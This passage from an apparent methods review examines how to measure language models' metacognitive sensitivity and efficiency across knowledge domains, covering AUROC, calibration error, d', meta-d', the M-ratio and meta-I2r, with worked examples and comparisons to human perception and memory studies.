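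Fleming and Lau point out that the correlation between confidence and correctness changes with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Someone who never rates an answer highly may get a low correlation without being any worse at noticing mistakes. Rahnev (2025) treats this tendency as a nuisance variable when assessing measures of metacognitive ability. AUROC avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the ratings, which stays the same if every rating rises or falls by the same amount.

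Overconfidence can lower AUROC when it pushes ratings to the top of the scale. If the model in the table added 30 points to every rating and stopped at 100, its ratings of 70 and 90 would both become 100. The ratings would no longer separate those two groups of answers, and AUROC would fall to 0.625. AUROC also tends to be higher on easier questions, which is why efficiency measures such as the M-ratio exist.

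### Moving a threshold and changing sensitivity

Someone who relies on a model usually picks a confidence threshold and checks every answer below it. With a threshold of 90, a user of the model in the table would check 75% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones. Lowering the threshold to 70 would save a lot of work, because the user would check only 20% of the right answers, but they would also check only 45% of the wrong ones. Both thresholds are points on the same curve. The model's sensitivity would improve only if the curve rose, so that the user could catch the same share of errors while checking fewer right answers.

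Comparing domains at a single threshold can confuse overconfidence with a poor ability to spot errors. Suppose the model's chemistry results have the same counts as its law results, but its ratings in chemistry are 80, 60 and 20. Its AUROC is 0.66 in both fields. With a threshold of 65 in both, however, the user would catch 45% of the errors in law and 75% in chemistry, so the model would seem much better at noticing its mistakes in chemistry. Raising the threshold in law to 75 would give the user the same result there.

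Servajean and Servajean moved a threshold in real models by changing the prompt. They had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 sort sentences into two classes, such as positive and negative, and in some prompts they warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. This threshold affects which answer a model chooses, not how confident it is, but it can likewise be separated from the model's ability to tell the classes apart. In signal detection theory, d' measures that ability in standard deviation units, and c measures where the model draws the line between the classes. Suppose a model calls 84% of positive sentences positive, and 16% of negative ones. After a warning about the answer "positive", it does so for 50% and 2%. Its d' is about 2 both times, while c has moved from 0 to about 1.

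The real models behaved much like this. GPT-5 shifted c away from the risky answer in all three tasks, to below −0.6 with one warning and above 0.6 with the opposite warning. Across all models and tasks, d' changed clearly in only four of 27 comparisons. However, three of those four were GPT-5's, and one was a difference of 41%, so a prompt about risk can sometimes change sensitivity too.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The corrected version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* gives little support for treating it as another way to move a threshold. Accuracy fell in all four models as temperature rose, so the answers themselves changed, which would not happen if only a threshold had moved. The models' token probabilities stayed about as informative about correctness in three of the four and became markedly more informative in the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Base.

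The same study is better evidence of a limitation of AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold when a user needs only one. Llama-3-8B-Base has a slightly higher AUROC than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions (0.847 against 0.833), but their ROC curves cross. On the fitted curves, a strict threshold that accepts only 5% of wrong answers keeps about 42% of the Instruct model's right answers and 37% of the Base model's. A lenient threshold that accepts half the wrong answers keeps about 90% of the Instruct model's right answers and 95% of the Base model's. A user who can tolerate very few errors should compare the models at the strict end of the curve before choosing one.

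### Perfectly calibrated and no help with errors

Cacioli describes two imaginary models, and the less useful one has the lower calibration error. It gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 90% of the time. The other is right only 80% of the time, but it gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

| | Always states 90% | States 95% or 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
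| Bias | 0 | +8 points |
| ECE | 0 | 16 points |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers because any cut-off accepts all of its answers or none. Suppose a user has 100 answers from each model and time to check 20. With the constant model, the user has to pick the 20 at random and will miss about eight of the ten errors. With the other model, the user checks the 20 answers marked 60% and finds every error, so the less accurate model gives the better result after checking. The Brier score also favours the less accurate model, but only narrowly, because its miscalibration cancels much of the benefit of its resolution.

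Real models can have nearly constant confidence. Cacioli found that seven small models rated nearly everything at 95 or above, although they were also badly overconfident.

Choosing a method by its calibration error can also make predictions worse. Gupta and Ramdas compared ways of recalibrating image classifiers and preferred a form of histogram binning, which sorts predictions into bins and replaces each one with the frequency observed in its bin. Resin re-examined this recommendation on a set of images with 100 classes. Histogram binning reduced average miscalibration, multiplied by 100, from 0.039 to 0.003, but it erased most of the differences between predictions. The share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled. A smoothed version of isotonic regression, which adjusts each class's probabilities without reversing their order and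 then rescales them to add up to 1, lowered miscalibration only to 0.033 but kept discrimination intact and gave the best Brier score.

Adjusting a language model's verbalised confidence does not change its answers, so the drop in accuracy would not carry over. But discrimination could still be lost. If a correction maps 70, 80 and 90 to the same value, the user can no longer tell which of those answers the model was more confident in.

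### What happens when domains are pooled

The made-up Model A from the opening example had an AUROC of 0.5 within each field but 0.70 across both. Counting pairs shows where such a rise comes from. Take a similar model that gets 90 of 100 questions right in law and 50 of 100 in chemistry, and states 90 for every law answer and 50 for every chemistry answer. Its AUROC is again 0.50 in each field. Pooling the 200 answers gives 140 right and 60 wrong, and therefore 8,400 pairs:

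- In 3,400 pairs, both answers come from the same field. All of these are ties, so they count for 1,700.
- In 4,500 pairs, the right answer is from law and the wrong one from chemistry. The right answer has the higher confidence every time.
- In 500 pairs, the right answer is from chemistry and the wrong one from law. The right answer has the lower confidence every time.

The pooled AUROC is (1,700 + 4,500) ÷ 8,400, or about 0.74. The rise above 0.50 comes entirely from comparing law answers with chemistry answers, so the model's confidence would not help a lawyer who asks only about law tell right answers from wrong ones.

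Any mixture of easy and hard questions can have this effect. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of about 0.87 across cases that differed in the strength and quality of the evidence. Some of that could have come from telling clear cases from unclear ones, so the researchers tested whether confidence still differed between right and wrong answers after adjusting for the evidence and the prompt format. It was 5.15 points higher on right answers, a statistically significant difference, so case difficulty doesn't fully explain the pooled score. However, this test doesn't measure the AUROC among cases of equal difficulty, which a doctor with a run of similar cases would need to know.

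Now suppose the accuracies stay the same but the confidence changes. In law, the model's stated confidence is 72 for right answers and 52 for wrong ones. In chemistry, it is 90 and 50. The AUROC is a perfect 1.00 in both fields, and the same threshold of 60 would catch every error in either. But the average confidence is 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 52 = 70 in law and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 in chemistry, so someone who looked only at the averages would think the model equally good at both.

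| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Bias | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90 or 50 by field: law | 90% | 90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| States 90 or 50 by field: chemistry | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| States 90 or 50 by field: pooled | 70% | 70 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Separates right from wrong: law | 90% | 70 | −20 | 1.00 |
| Separates right from wrong: chemistry | 50% | 70 | +20 | 1.00 |
| Separates right from wrong: pooled | 70% | 70 | 0 | 1.00 |

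The pooled bias is zero for both models. For the model that separates right from wrong answers, this is because underconfidence in law cancels overconfidence in chemistry. Its pooled AUROC is also 1.00, so its summary looks flawless. The ratings do contain the information about the two fields that the summary leaves out, since 90 of the law answers are rated above 60 and only 50 of the chemistry answers are. But a user can get this information only after learning from marked answers that 60 is the right threshold.

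### Which figures to report

A report on a model's confidence by domain needs to include the bias in each domain, the type 2 AUROC in each domain, and the relation between average confidence and accuracy across domains. If it also needs one overall figure for sensitivity, the researcher can calculate it using only pairs of answers from the same domain. The model that states 90 or 50 depending on the field would then score 0.50 instead of 0.74.

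With two domains, a researcher can compare the difference in accuracy with the difference in average confidence. Both imaginary models are 40 points more accurate in law than in chemistry. Average confidence is also 40 points higher in law for the model that states 90 or 50 depending on the field, but it is the same in both fields for the model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With more domains, a researcher can plot average confidence against accuracy, with one point for each domain. If a model is 15 points overconfident in every domain, its points still form a line with the correct slope, and its confidence ranks the domains perfectly. If the points form a flat line, the model is about equally confident in every domain. *LADDER* also separates the overall level from differences between domains when it scores estimates of accuracy by subject.

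Bias and low AUROC within a domain have different remedies. With enough graded answers, a user can correct bias without changing the model, by lowering its confidence scores in chemistry and raising them in law. Low AUROC is harder to fix and may require a different confidence signal or a different model.

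## Correcting for how hard each domain is

If a model's type 2 AUROC is 0.76 in law and 0.63 in chemistry, it may be bad at monitoring its chemistry answers, or it may just be less accurate in chemistry. A model that made perfect use of its evidence could get the same two scores by being right 80% of the time in law and 65% in chemistry.

Signal detection theory explains why. Suppose a model is given statements about law, half of them true, and has to sort them into true and false. The theory treats the model's evidence about each statement as a single number, which is higher the truer the statement seems. True statements tend to get higher numbers than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The model answers "true" when the number is above a cut-off and "false" when it is below. The further the number is from the cut-off, the more reason the model has to be confident.

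Confidence separates right answers from errors well when the evidence is strong, because most right answers then lie far from the cut-off, while most errors fall only just on the wrong side of it. With weak evidence, both lie close to the cut-off, so even a model that uses its evidence perfectly can't separate them well by confidence.

The scores of 0.76 and 0.63 are for an ideal observer, an imaginary test-taker whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each answer. It would get these scores if the evidence followed two bell curves of equal width, and if it favoured neither answer and could grade its confidence finely. Anyone who ranked law above chemistry on these scores would be ranking the two fields by difficulty.

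Studies that correlate scores across domains have a related problem. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* warns that people's AUROC scores in two domains can be correlated just because their performance in those domains is, which could be mistaken for a general metacognitive ability.

### Measuring performance with d'

Correcting for difficulty requires a measure of how well the model does the task itself. Accuracy is not ideal, because it also depends on how strongly the model favours one of the answers. In the earlier example, the model became less likely to answer "positive" after a warning, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 74%, although it could tell the two classes apart as well as before.

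The measure d' avoids this. It uses two proportions, which concern the model's answers and not its confidence. The hit rate is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that it calls true. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Since 80% of the curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, z(0.80) is 0.84, and z(0.20) is −0.84.

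The formula follows from the two overlapping curves. Suppose the evidence for false statements has a mean of 0 and the evidence for true statements has a mean of d', both with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is k. The false-alarm rate is the share of false statements above k, so k = −z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of true statements above k, so d' − k = z(hit rate). Adding the two equations gives d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

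If the model labels 80% of the true statements about law as true, and 20% of the false ones, its d' in law is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If the rates in chemistry are 65% and 35%, its d' is 0.385 + 0.385 = 0.77. A model that guesses has a d' of zero. If a model has no bias towards either answer, a d' of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a d' of 2 to 84%. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers usually add half a response to each count before calculating the rates.

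### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Meta-d' measures the quality of the model's confidence ratings in the same units as d'. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings.

Suppose the model can rate each answer only "high" or "low", and gives a high rating to 60% of its right answers in both fields. It also gives a high rating to 32% of its wrong answers in law and 48% of them in chemistry. An ideal observer with the same d' would have done better in both fields:

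| | Law | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 1.68 | 0.77 |
| Right answers rated high | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers rated high | 32% | 48% |
| Wrong answers an ideal observer would rate high | 21% | 42% |
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| meta-d' | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| M-ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In law, the model's answers show a d' of 1.68, but its confidence ratings are only as good as those of an ideal observer with a d' of 1.18. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the M-ratio, 0.70. In chemistry, 0.54 divided by 0.77 is also 0.70. The model's confidence is less useful to a chemist than to a lawyer, as the AUROC shows, but its ratings lose the same proportion of the available information in both fields. Because its confidence reports in chemistry already meet the standard of those in law, closing the gap requires improving the model's knowledge of chemistry.

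Liu and colleagues also list subtracting d' from meta-d' as a correction. In the example, this gives −0.50 in law and −0.23 in chemistry, so chemistry would appear to be the better-monitored field. But when two fields lose the same proportion of evidence, the difference is more negative in the field with the higher d'.

With more than two ratings, no single value of meta-d' will reproduce every proportion exactly, so a program has to look for the closest fit. The usual method is maximum likelihood:

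1. Count how often the model gave each rating, separately for right and wrong answers and for "true" and "false" responses.
2. Choose a trial value of meta-d' and trial positions for the confidence cut-offs on either side of the main cut-off. Keep the main cut-off in the same position relative to d' as in the model's own answers, so that a preference for answering "true" does not affect the result.
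3. Work out how often an ideal observer with those values would give each rating.
4. Calculate how probable the model's actual counts would be if the ideal observer's proportions were correct.
5. Adjust the values until no others make the counts more probable.

Maximum likelihood produces a single best value, while a Bayesian fit produces a probability distribution over plausible values, which makes it easier to see how uncertain the estimate is. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) introduced a hierarchical Bayesian version for studies with many participants. It assumes that the participants' M-ratios come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual values together. Participants with few trials get estimates closer to the group average, because their own data provide little information. A researcher could treat language models, or domains, as the participants. This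 would make the estimates for small domains more stable, but it would also pull an unusual domain's estimate towards the others, and unusual domains may be what the researcher is looking for.

### Three models on three two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied this method to the three models from their experiment with risk warnings, using the same three tasks without the warnings. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The researchers started a new conversation for each sentence, and the model gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. They used 10,000 sentences for each estimate, or 20,000 for the first task, where the models made so few errors that meta-d' was harder to estimate.

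| Model and task | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek, speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek, missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
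| Mistral, positive or negative | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The M-ratios run from about 0.65 to 0.90, and all nine are clearly below 1. For each model, AUROC falls from task to task in the same order as d', and the rank correlation between the two across the nine combinations of model and task is 0.9. The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly between tasks, although AUROC alone would suggest that both models monitor themselves much better when judging sentiment than on the other tasks. Mistral's M-ratio did differ significantly, and was 0.13 higher for sentiment than for the speech-or-writing task and 0.20 higher than for the missing "the" task.

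AUROC and the M-ratio can rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant. When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, however, AUROC mostly led to the same conclusions as the M-ratio. The models' d' values were similar on two of the three tasks. On the missing "the" task, GPT-5's d' was more than double that of the others, but its M-ratio was also the highest, though not by a conclusive margin. AUROC is therefore most likely to mislead when a researcher compares one model across domains of different difficulty.

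Difficulty probably explains only part of why AUROC varied so much. The models used the full rating scale only for sentiment, and on the other tasks Mistral used almost only two of the five ratings. Coarse ratings produce ties, which lower AUROC. On the missing "the" task, Mistral's meta-d' was 0.86. An ideal observer with that meta-d' and finely graded confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.64, but Mistral's was 0.55. Coarse ratings affect meta-d' less because the fitting accounts for how many ratings the model used.

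Comparing school or professional subjects this way would take many questions, because the estimates are imprecise. Even with 10,000 sentences, Mistral's M-ratio on the missing "the" has a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.81. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so with 250 questions it would be more than six times as wide. It would then range from no metacognitive efficiency to well above the ideal. The three tasks also only involve classifying sentences, so they show how AUROC and the M-ratio behave, but not whether GPT-5 monitors its own accuracy better in law than in chemistry.

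### Why the M-ratio fails for open-ended questions

The M-ratio requires a two-way decision because it depends on d', which is calculated from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. A question such as "In which English county was Henry I born?" gives neither rate, because there are no true and false statements to sort. Four-choice exam questions such as those in MMLU do not fit either, since the M-ratio allows only two stimuli and two responses, as Fitousi (2025) notes in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*.

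If a researcher relabels the data, a program will still produce an M-ratio, but the ratio will no longer correct for how hard the domain is. The relabeling usually treats "the answer is correct" and "the answer is wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus, and high or low confidence as the response. d' then measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what meta-d' is supposed to measure, and both numbers come from the same table of correctness by confidence.

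The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* made this mistake, and Cacioli has since withdrawn its M-ratios. The relabelling forces the ratio close to 1, and the remaining variation comes from violations of the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. Consistent with this, the withdrawn M-ratios put the models and conditions in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.95) as a simple measure of how much more widely confidence varies among wrong answers than among right ones. When Cacioli switched to a measure that suits open-ended questions, the ranking of the models by efficiency reversed. That new ranking also failed to hold up, because it depended on marking errors that he later corrected.

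Servajean and Servajean are a little more permissive, accepting that a researcher can apply meta-d' to open-ended questions by relabelling answers as correct or incorrect, but they warn that its assumptions may not hold in that case. Cacioli objects more strongly, arguing that even if the assumptions held, the ratio computed from relabelled answers would be close to 1 for every model and so could not be used to distinguish good monitors from bad ones.

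*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026), a later study that builds on the withdrawn M-ratios, shows how unstable they can be. Cacioli tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16-bit precision and in a version compressed to save memory. Of four domains, arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio in the compressed version (0.61) and the highest in the 16-bit version (1.54). The rank correlation between the two sets of M-ratios was zero.

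Because the questions were open-ended, these figures don't measure how well the model monitors its own answers about the arts. They do show how much dividing by a small number can change a ranking. Every d' in the comparison was below 1. For arts and literature, d' fell from 0.89 to 0.56 and meta-d' rose from 0.54 to 0.86, so dividing meta-d' by d' moved the domain from last place to first. Its AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. The AUROC ranking of the four domains did not change between the versions, though this was partly luck, because three of the four scores in the 16-bit version lie within 0.012 of each other.

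### Metacognitive information

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with normalised metacognitive information, or meta-I2r. Dayan (2023) introduced this measure in *Metacognitive Information Theory* as the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that knowing the model's confidence removes. It requires only a record of whether each answer was correct and how confident the model was, with no need for bell curves or a two-way decision.

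Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If a proportion p of a model's answers are correct, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of correctness is 1 bit when half the answers are correct, which is when correctness is hardest to predict, and 0 when all are correct or all are wrong.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. It gives high confidence to 48 of the 60 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones.

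- Before anyone looks at the confidence, 60% of the answers are correct, and h(0.6) is 0.971 bits.
- Among the 60 answers with high confidence, 48 are correct. That is 80%, and h(0.8) is 0.722.
- Among the 40 answers with low confidence, 12 are correct. That is 30%, and h(0.3) is 0.881.
- The average uncertainty that remains is 0.6 × 0.722 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.786 bits.

Confidence has removed 0.971 − 0.786 = 0.185 bits of uncertainty. Dividing this by the original 0.971 bits gives a meta-I2r of 0.19. This score is not directly comparable to the type 2 AUROC of 0.75 for the same answers, because a useless signal scores 0 on meta-I2r and 0.5 on AUROC.

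The calculation doesn't measure whether high confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones. If the model had swapped the words "low" and "high", the result would still be 0.19, since a listener who knew about the swap could learn just as much from the ratings. A researcher therefore also needs AUROC or a correlation to check the direction.

### Small samples and the permutation correction

Meta-I2r is never negative, and in a small sample it is almost always above zero even if confidence is worthless. By luck alone, some confidence levels will contain a few more right answers than others, and the formula counts every such difference as information. For a useless signal, the average error is approximately

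(number of confidence levels − 1) ÷ (2 × number of questions × 0.693) bits

With two levels and 100 questions, the upward bias is 0.007 bits, which hardly matters. With eight levels it is 0.05 bits, enough to make a useless signal look slightly informative. The bias matters most when comparing domains, because it is larger for domains with fewer questions.

Cacioli corrects for this with a permutation test. The program shuffles the confidence values among the answers, which removes any real connection between confidence and correctness but keeps the number of right answers and the distribution of confidence the same. It recalculates the score and repeats this 2,000 times. The average shuffled score estimates how much luck adds to the real score, and the program subtracts it. In the example above, this would lower 0.19 to about 0.18. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled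 ones, confidence probably carries some information about correctness.

On 5,000 trivia questions, the corrected scores of the four models in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 0.300 for Llama-3-8B-Base, all well above the scores produced by shuffling. Llama-3-8B-Base was also the least accurate of the four and Gemma-2 the most accurate, so although AUROC tends to rise with one observer's performance as the task gets easier, it does not always rise with performance from one model to another.

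Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of how finely the researcher divides the confidence scale. Dayan regards it as an advantage that meta-I2r rises when someone makes good use of more levels, because finer distinctions are more useful to the listener. But it means a score from a two-way choice to keep or withdraw an answer can't be compared with one from eleven bands of a 0–100 scale. Cacioli divided token probabilities into eight levels for each model and set of questions, and kept the boundaries fixed as the temperature changed. As with calibration error, a comparison between domains needs the same boundaries in each.

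### Meta-I2r is only partly corrected for difficulty

Dividing by the entropy of correctness corrects for the fact that a model with very few errors leaves little uncertainty for its confidence to remove. It does not correct for the lack of evidence in a hard domain, which the M-ratio was designed to do. According to Dayan, an ideal observer with a d' of 1 removes 0.052 of the 0.89 bits of uncertainty, so its meta-I2r is about 0.06. The same calculation with a d' of 2 gives about 0.19, although both observers have an M-ratio of 1. An easy domain can therefore get three times the score of a hard one even if the model uses its evidence equally well in both.

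Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used meta-I2r on multiple-choice, mathematical and open-ended questions in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They warn against treating meta-I2r as independent of accuracy and report it beside accuracy, AUROC and calibration error. A stricter measure by Meyen and colleagues compares the information in the ratings with the minimum and maximum possible at a given accuracy. With more than two options, it requires the model's confidence in each possible answer, which a model that gives one answer and one number doesn't provide.

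Meta-I2r may add little to AUROC in practice, since the two measures ranked the four models identically on both sets of questions in Cacioli's study. Meta-I2r is best thought of as another measure of sensitivity, and only loosely as a measure of efficiency. Its zero point is useful because it means "no information".

Researchers also disagree about whether the measure suits questions with many possible answers. Cacioli describes it as valid for any task. Fitousi objects that the original measure was built for two-choice tasks, and proposes a more general one that accounts for which option was correct and which one the person chose. The general version needs a fixed list of options, so it could work for MMLU but not for free text. The original calculation is enough for a user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, because that only requires distinguishing right answers from wrong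 ones.

Dayan gives one case in which meta-I2r is clearly more helpful than the M-ratio. In a simulation, an observer with a d' of 1 gets accurate new information after answering and before rating its confidence. Its M-ratio is 4.5, which is hard to interpret because 1 is supposed to be ideal. Its meta-I2r is 0.7, meaning that its confidence removes 70% of the uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. A language model that commits to an answer, checks it in writing and then rates its confidence could gain information in the same way.

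### How well the corrections work

Researchers long assumed that the M-ratio was independent of difficulty. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested this assumption for 17 measures, using six large datasets from people doing two-choice visual tasks. He measured the effect of difficulty by comparing the same participants' scores on easier and harder images. He also recoded the confidence ratings to push them up or down, which showed how each measure responds to a general tendency to give high or low ratings. A perfect measure would not change in either test. The results below are in standard deviations, and anything under about 0.3 is small.

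| Measure | Change when the task is easier | Change when ratings are higher |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| meta-d' | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | +0.43 |
| AUROC divided by the AUROC expected from d' | −0.39 | +0.09 |
| meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |

AUROC depends strongly on difficulty. The M-ratio removes nearly all of that dependence but slightly overcorrects, which makes the easier task look a little worse. Subtraction overcorrects much more, as in the example of law and chemistry, and Rahnev advises against it. Meta-noise comes from a model in which random noise disturbs a person's confidence cut-offs but not their answers. High ratings shift it in the opposite direction from the M-ratio, so a difference between domains that appears on both measures is unlikely to be a by-product of overconfidence.

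Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect and that the M-ratio is still a good default. He adds some conditions, and language-model tests often break them:

- The task should be fairly easy, with a d' above 1, because dividing by a smaller number makes the ratio unstable. But it should not be too easy. Rahnev left out participants with accuracy above 95%, a level that current models often exceed on standard exams.
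- Each person needs at least 100 trials, and ideally 400 if the aim is to compare individuals. With 50 trials, scores from odd and even trials had an average correlation of only 0.42 across the 17 measures. These are minimums for telling people apart, and far too low for detecting a difference of 0.1 between two domains.
- All the questions should be equally difficult. Mixing easy and hard ones inflates the M-ratio, because confidence can then follow the difficulty of the question. A set of law questions that ranges from basic definitions to obscure case law may therefore get a higher M-ratio than a more uniform set of chemistry questions.

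An M-ratio below 1 does not prove that information is lost between the answer and the rating, since other kinds of noise can produce the same result.

The M-ratio's good result shows that it works across harder and easier versions of the same task in people. Using it to compare fields of knowledge in language models is an extrapolation. Changing an image's contrast makes a task harder but gives no reason to think that the person's ability to self-monitor has changed, so any change in the score must be measurement error. Rahnev points out that this reasoning does not apply well when the task itself changes. Law and chemistry differ in more than difficulty. Meta-I2r was not among the 17 measures tested.

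### Which measure suits which format

For two-choice questions with confidence ratings, the M-ratio is the best available measure of efficiency, provided d' is above 1 in every domain and there are thousands of questions. Law and chemistry are easiest to put into this format as statements to mark true or false. The report should also give d', meta-d' and AUROC for each domain, because a user who wants to catch errors needs to know the sensitivity, whatever its cause.

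The M-ratio is unreliable in any domain where d' is below 1. In that case, Rahnev advises checking the result against both an uncorrected measure and a difference measure, because their errors run in opposite directions. If chemistry looks worse than law on both AUROC and meta-d' minus d', difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

For questions with four options and for open-ended questions, a researcher should report AUROC and accuracy, and can add meta-I2r with its permutation correction. The same measures apply when the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw an answer, which gives two levels of confidence. None of these measures fully corrects for difficulty, so the test has to be designed to control for it. The researcher can pick questions so that the model is about equally accurate in each domain, and then compare AUROC directly. However, the matched questions may no longer be typical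 of their domain. If a model is much better at law than at chemistry, matching requires unusually hard law questions or unusually easy chemistry questions.

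## How perception and memory research compares domains

Psychologists have long compared people's metacognition across domains, usually perception and memory. They want to know whether someone who is good at judging the accuracy of their perception is also good at judging the accuracy of their memory. Metacognition is domain-general if one ability serves both, and domain-specific if a person can be good at one and poor at the other.

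### The standard design

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Give each person two tasks with the same response format, such as choosing between two items on a screen.
2. Hold difficulty steady. In a perception task, a program can use a "staircase", which makes the next choice harder after several right answers and easier after an error, until everyone is right about equally often.
3. Ask for a confidence rating after each answer.
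4. Calculate each person's metacognitive efficiency in each task, normally as the M-ratio (meta-d' divided by d').
5. Compare the average efficiency in the two tasks, and correlate the two sets of scores across people.

Comparing averages and computing the correlation can give very different impressions. Suppose every person's M-ratio is exactly 0.2 lower for perception than for memory. Everyone is then worse at judging their perception, but the correlation is 1, because the people who judge their own performance best in one task also do so in the other. Only the correlation bears on whether people have a single general ability.

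### Experiments with healthy people

Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, closely matched a perception task and a memory task. In the perception task, participants picked the brighter of two stimuli. In the memory task, they studied nine stimuli and then picked the studied one from each of a series of pairs. Both tasks used words and abstract shapes. The 24 people in the analysis were right 77% of the time in perception and 78% in memory, with similar average confidence. But their metacognitive efficiency was higher for memory (M-ratio above 1) than for perception (below 1). Across people, the correlation between efficiency in the two tasks was −0.08.

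The memory and perception tasks were matched in difficulty only on average. People were right on 89% of the words and 67% of the shapes in the memory task, compared with 81% and 73% in the perception task. Mixing difficulty levels inflates the M-ratio, so the wider gap between words and shapes in the memory task could have favoured memory. But efficiency was still higher for memory when Morales and colleagues estimated it separately for words and shapes, so the mixture doesn't explain the result.

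Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, tested whether the correlation between metacognitive efficiency in perception and in memory depends on the form of the question. They ran three online experiments with 100 people each, using clusters of circles for both domains. In the first, both tasks offered two alternatives. People chose which cluster had the larger circles in the perception task, and which of two patterns they had just studied in the memory task. The correlation was 0.31. In the second, the memory task became a yes/no question about a single pattern, and the correlation fell to 0.07. In the third, people judged a single stimulus in both tasks, and the correlation was 0.09.

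Lee and colleagues suspect that the "no" answers cause the problem. Someone who says "no, I haven't seen this pattern" must judge how sure they are from an absence of evidence, which may be a different skill. The explanation is plausible but not well established, because the drop from 0.31 to 0.07 was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.04).

The largest of these studies, *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults four two-choice tasks. They had to remember word pairs, answer general-knowledge questions, judge which circle held more dots, and add up the numbers in a short string while remembering its letters. Because each task had only 40 questions, the researchers used a hierarchical model, which they extended to estimate the correlations between tasks. The six correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and all were credibly above zero except the one between dots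 and word pairs, the two tasks most like those in the other two studies. The strongest correlation was between general knowledge and dots, although people's performance on those two tasks was unrelated.

For perception and memory alone, the results look like this:

| Study | People analysed | Rated answers per task | Simple correlation | Hierarchical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morales and colleagues | 24 | 108 | −0.08 | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.83) |
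| Lee and colleagues, two alternatives in both | 96 | 120 | 0.31 | |
| Lee and colleagues, yes/no in memory | 93 | 120 | 0.07 | |
| Lee and colleagues, yes/no in both | 94 | 120 | 0.09 | |
| *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* | 181 (172 for the simple correlation) | 40 | 0.10 | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) |

### Patients with brain damage

If one part of the brain supported all metacognition, damage to it should make people worse at judging both their own perception and their own memory. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex, eleven with damage to the temporal lobe, and 19 healthy people. Each person made 200 choices about which circle held more dots and 200 about which of two words had been on a list.

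The three groups were about equally accurate and equally confident, but their efficiency differed:

| | Perception M-ratio | Memory M-ratio | Domain-generality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal damage | 0.46 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Healthy | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.38 |

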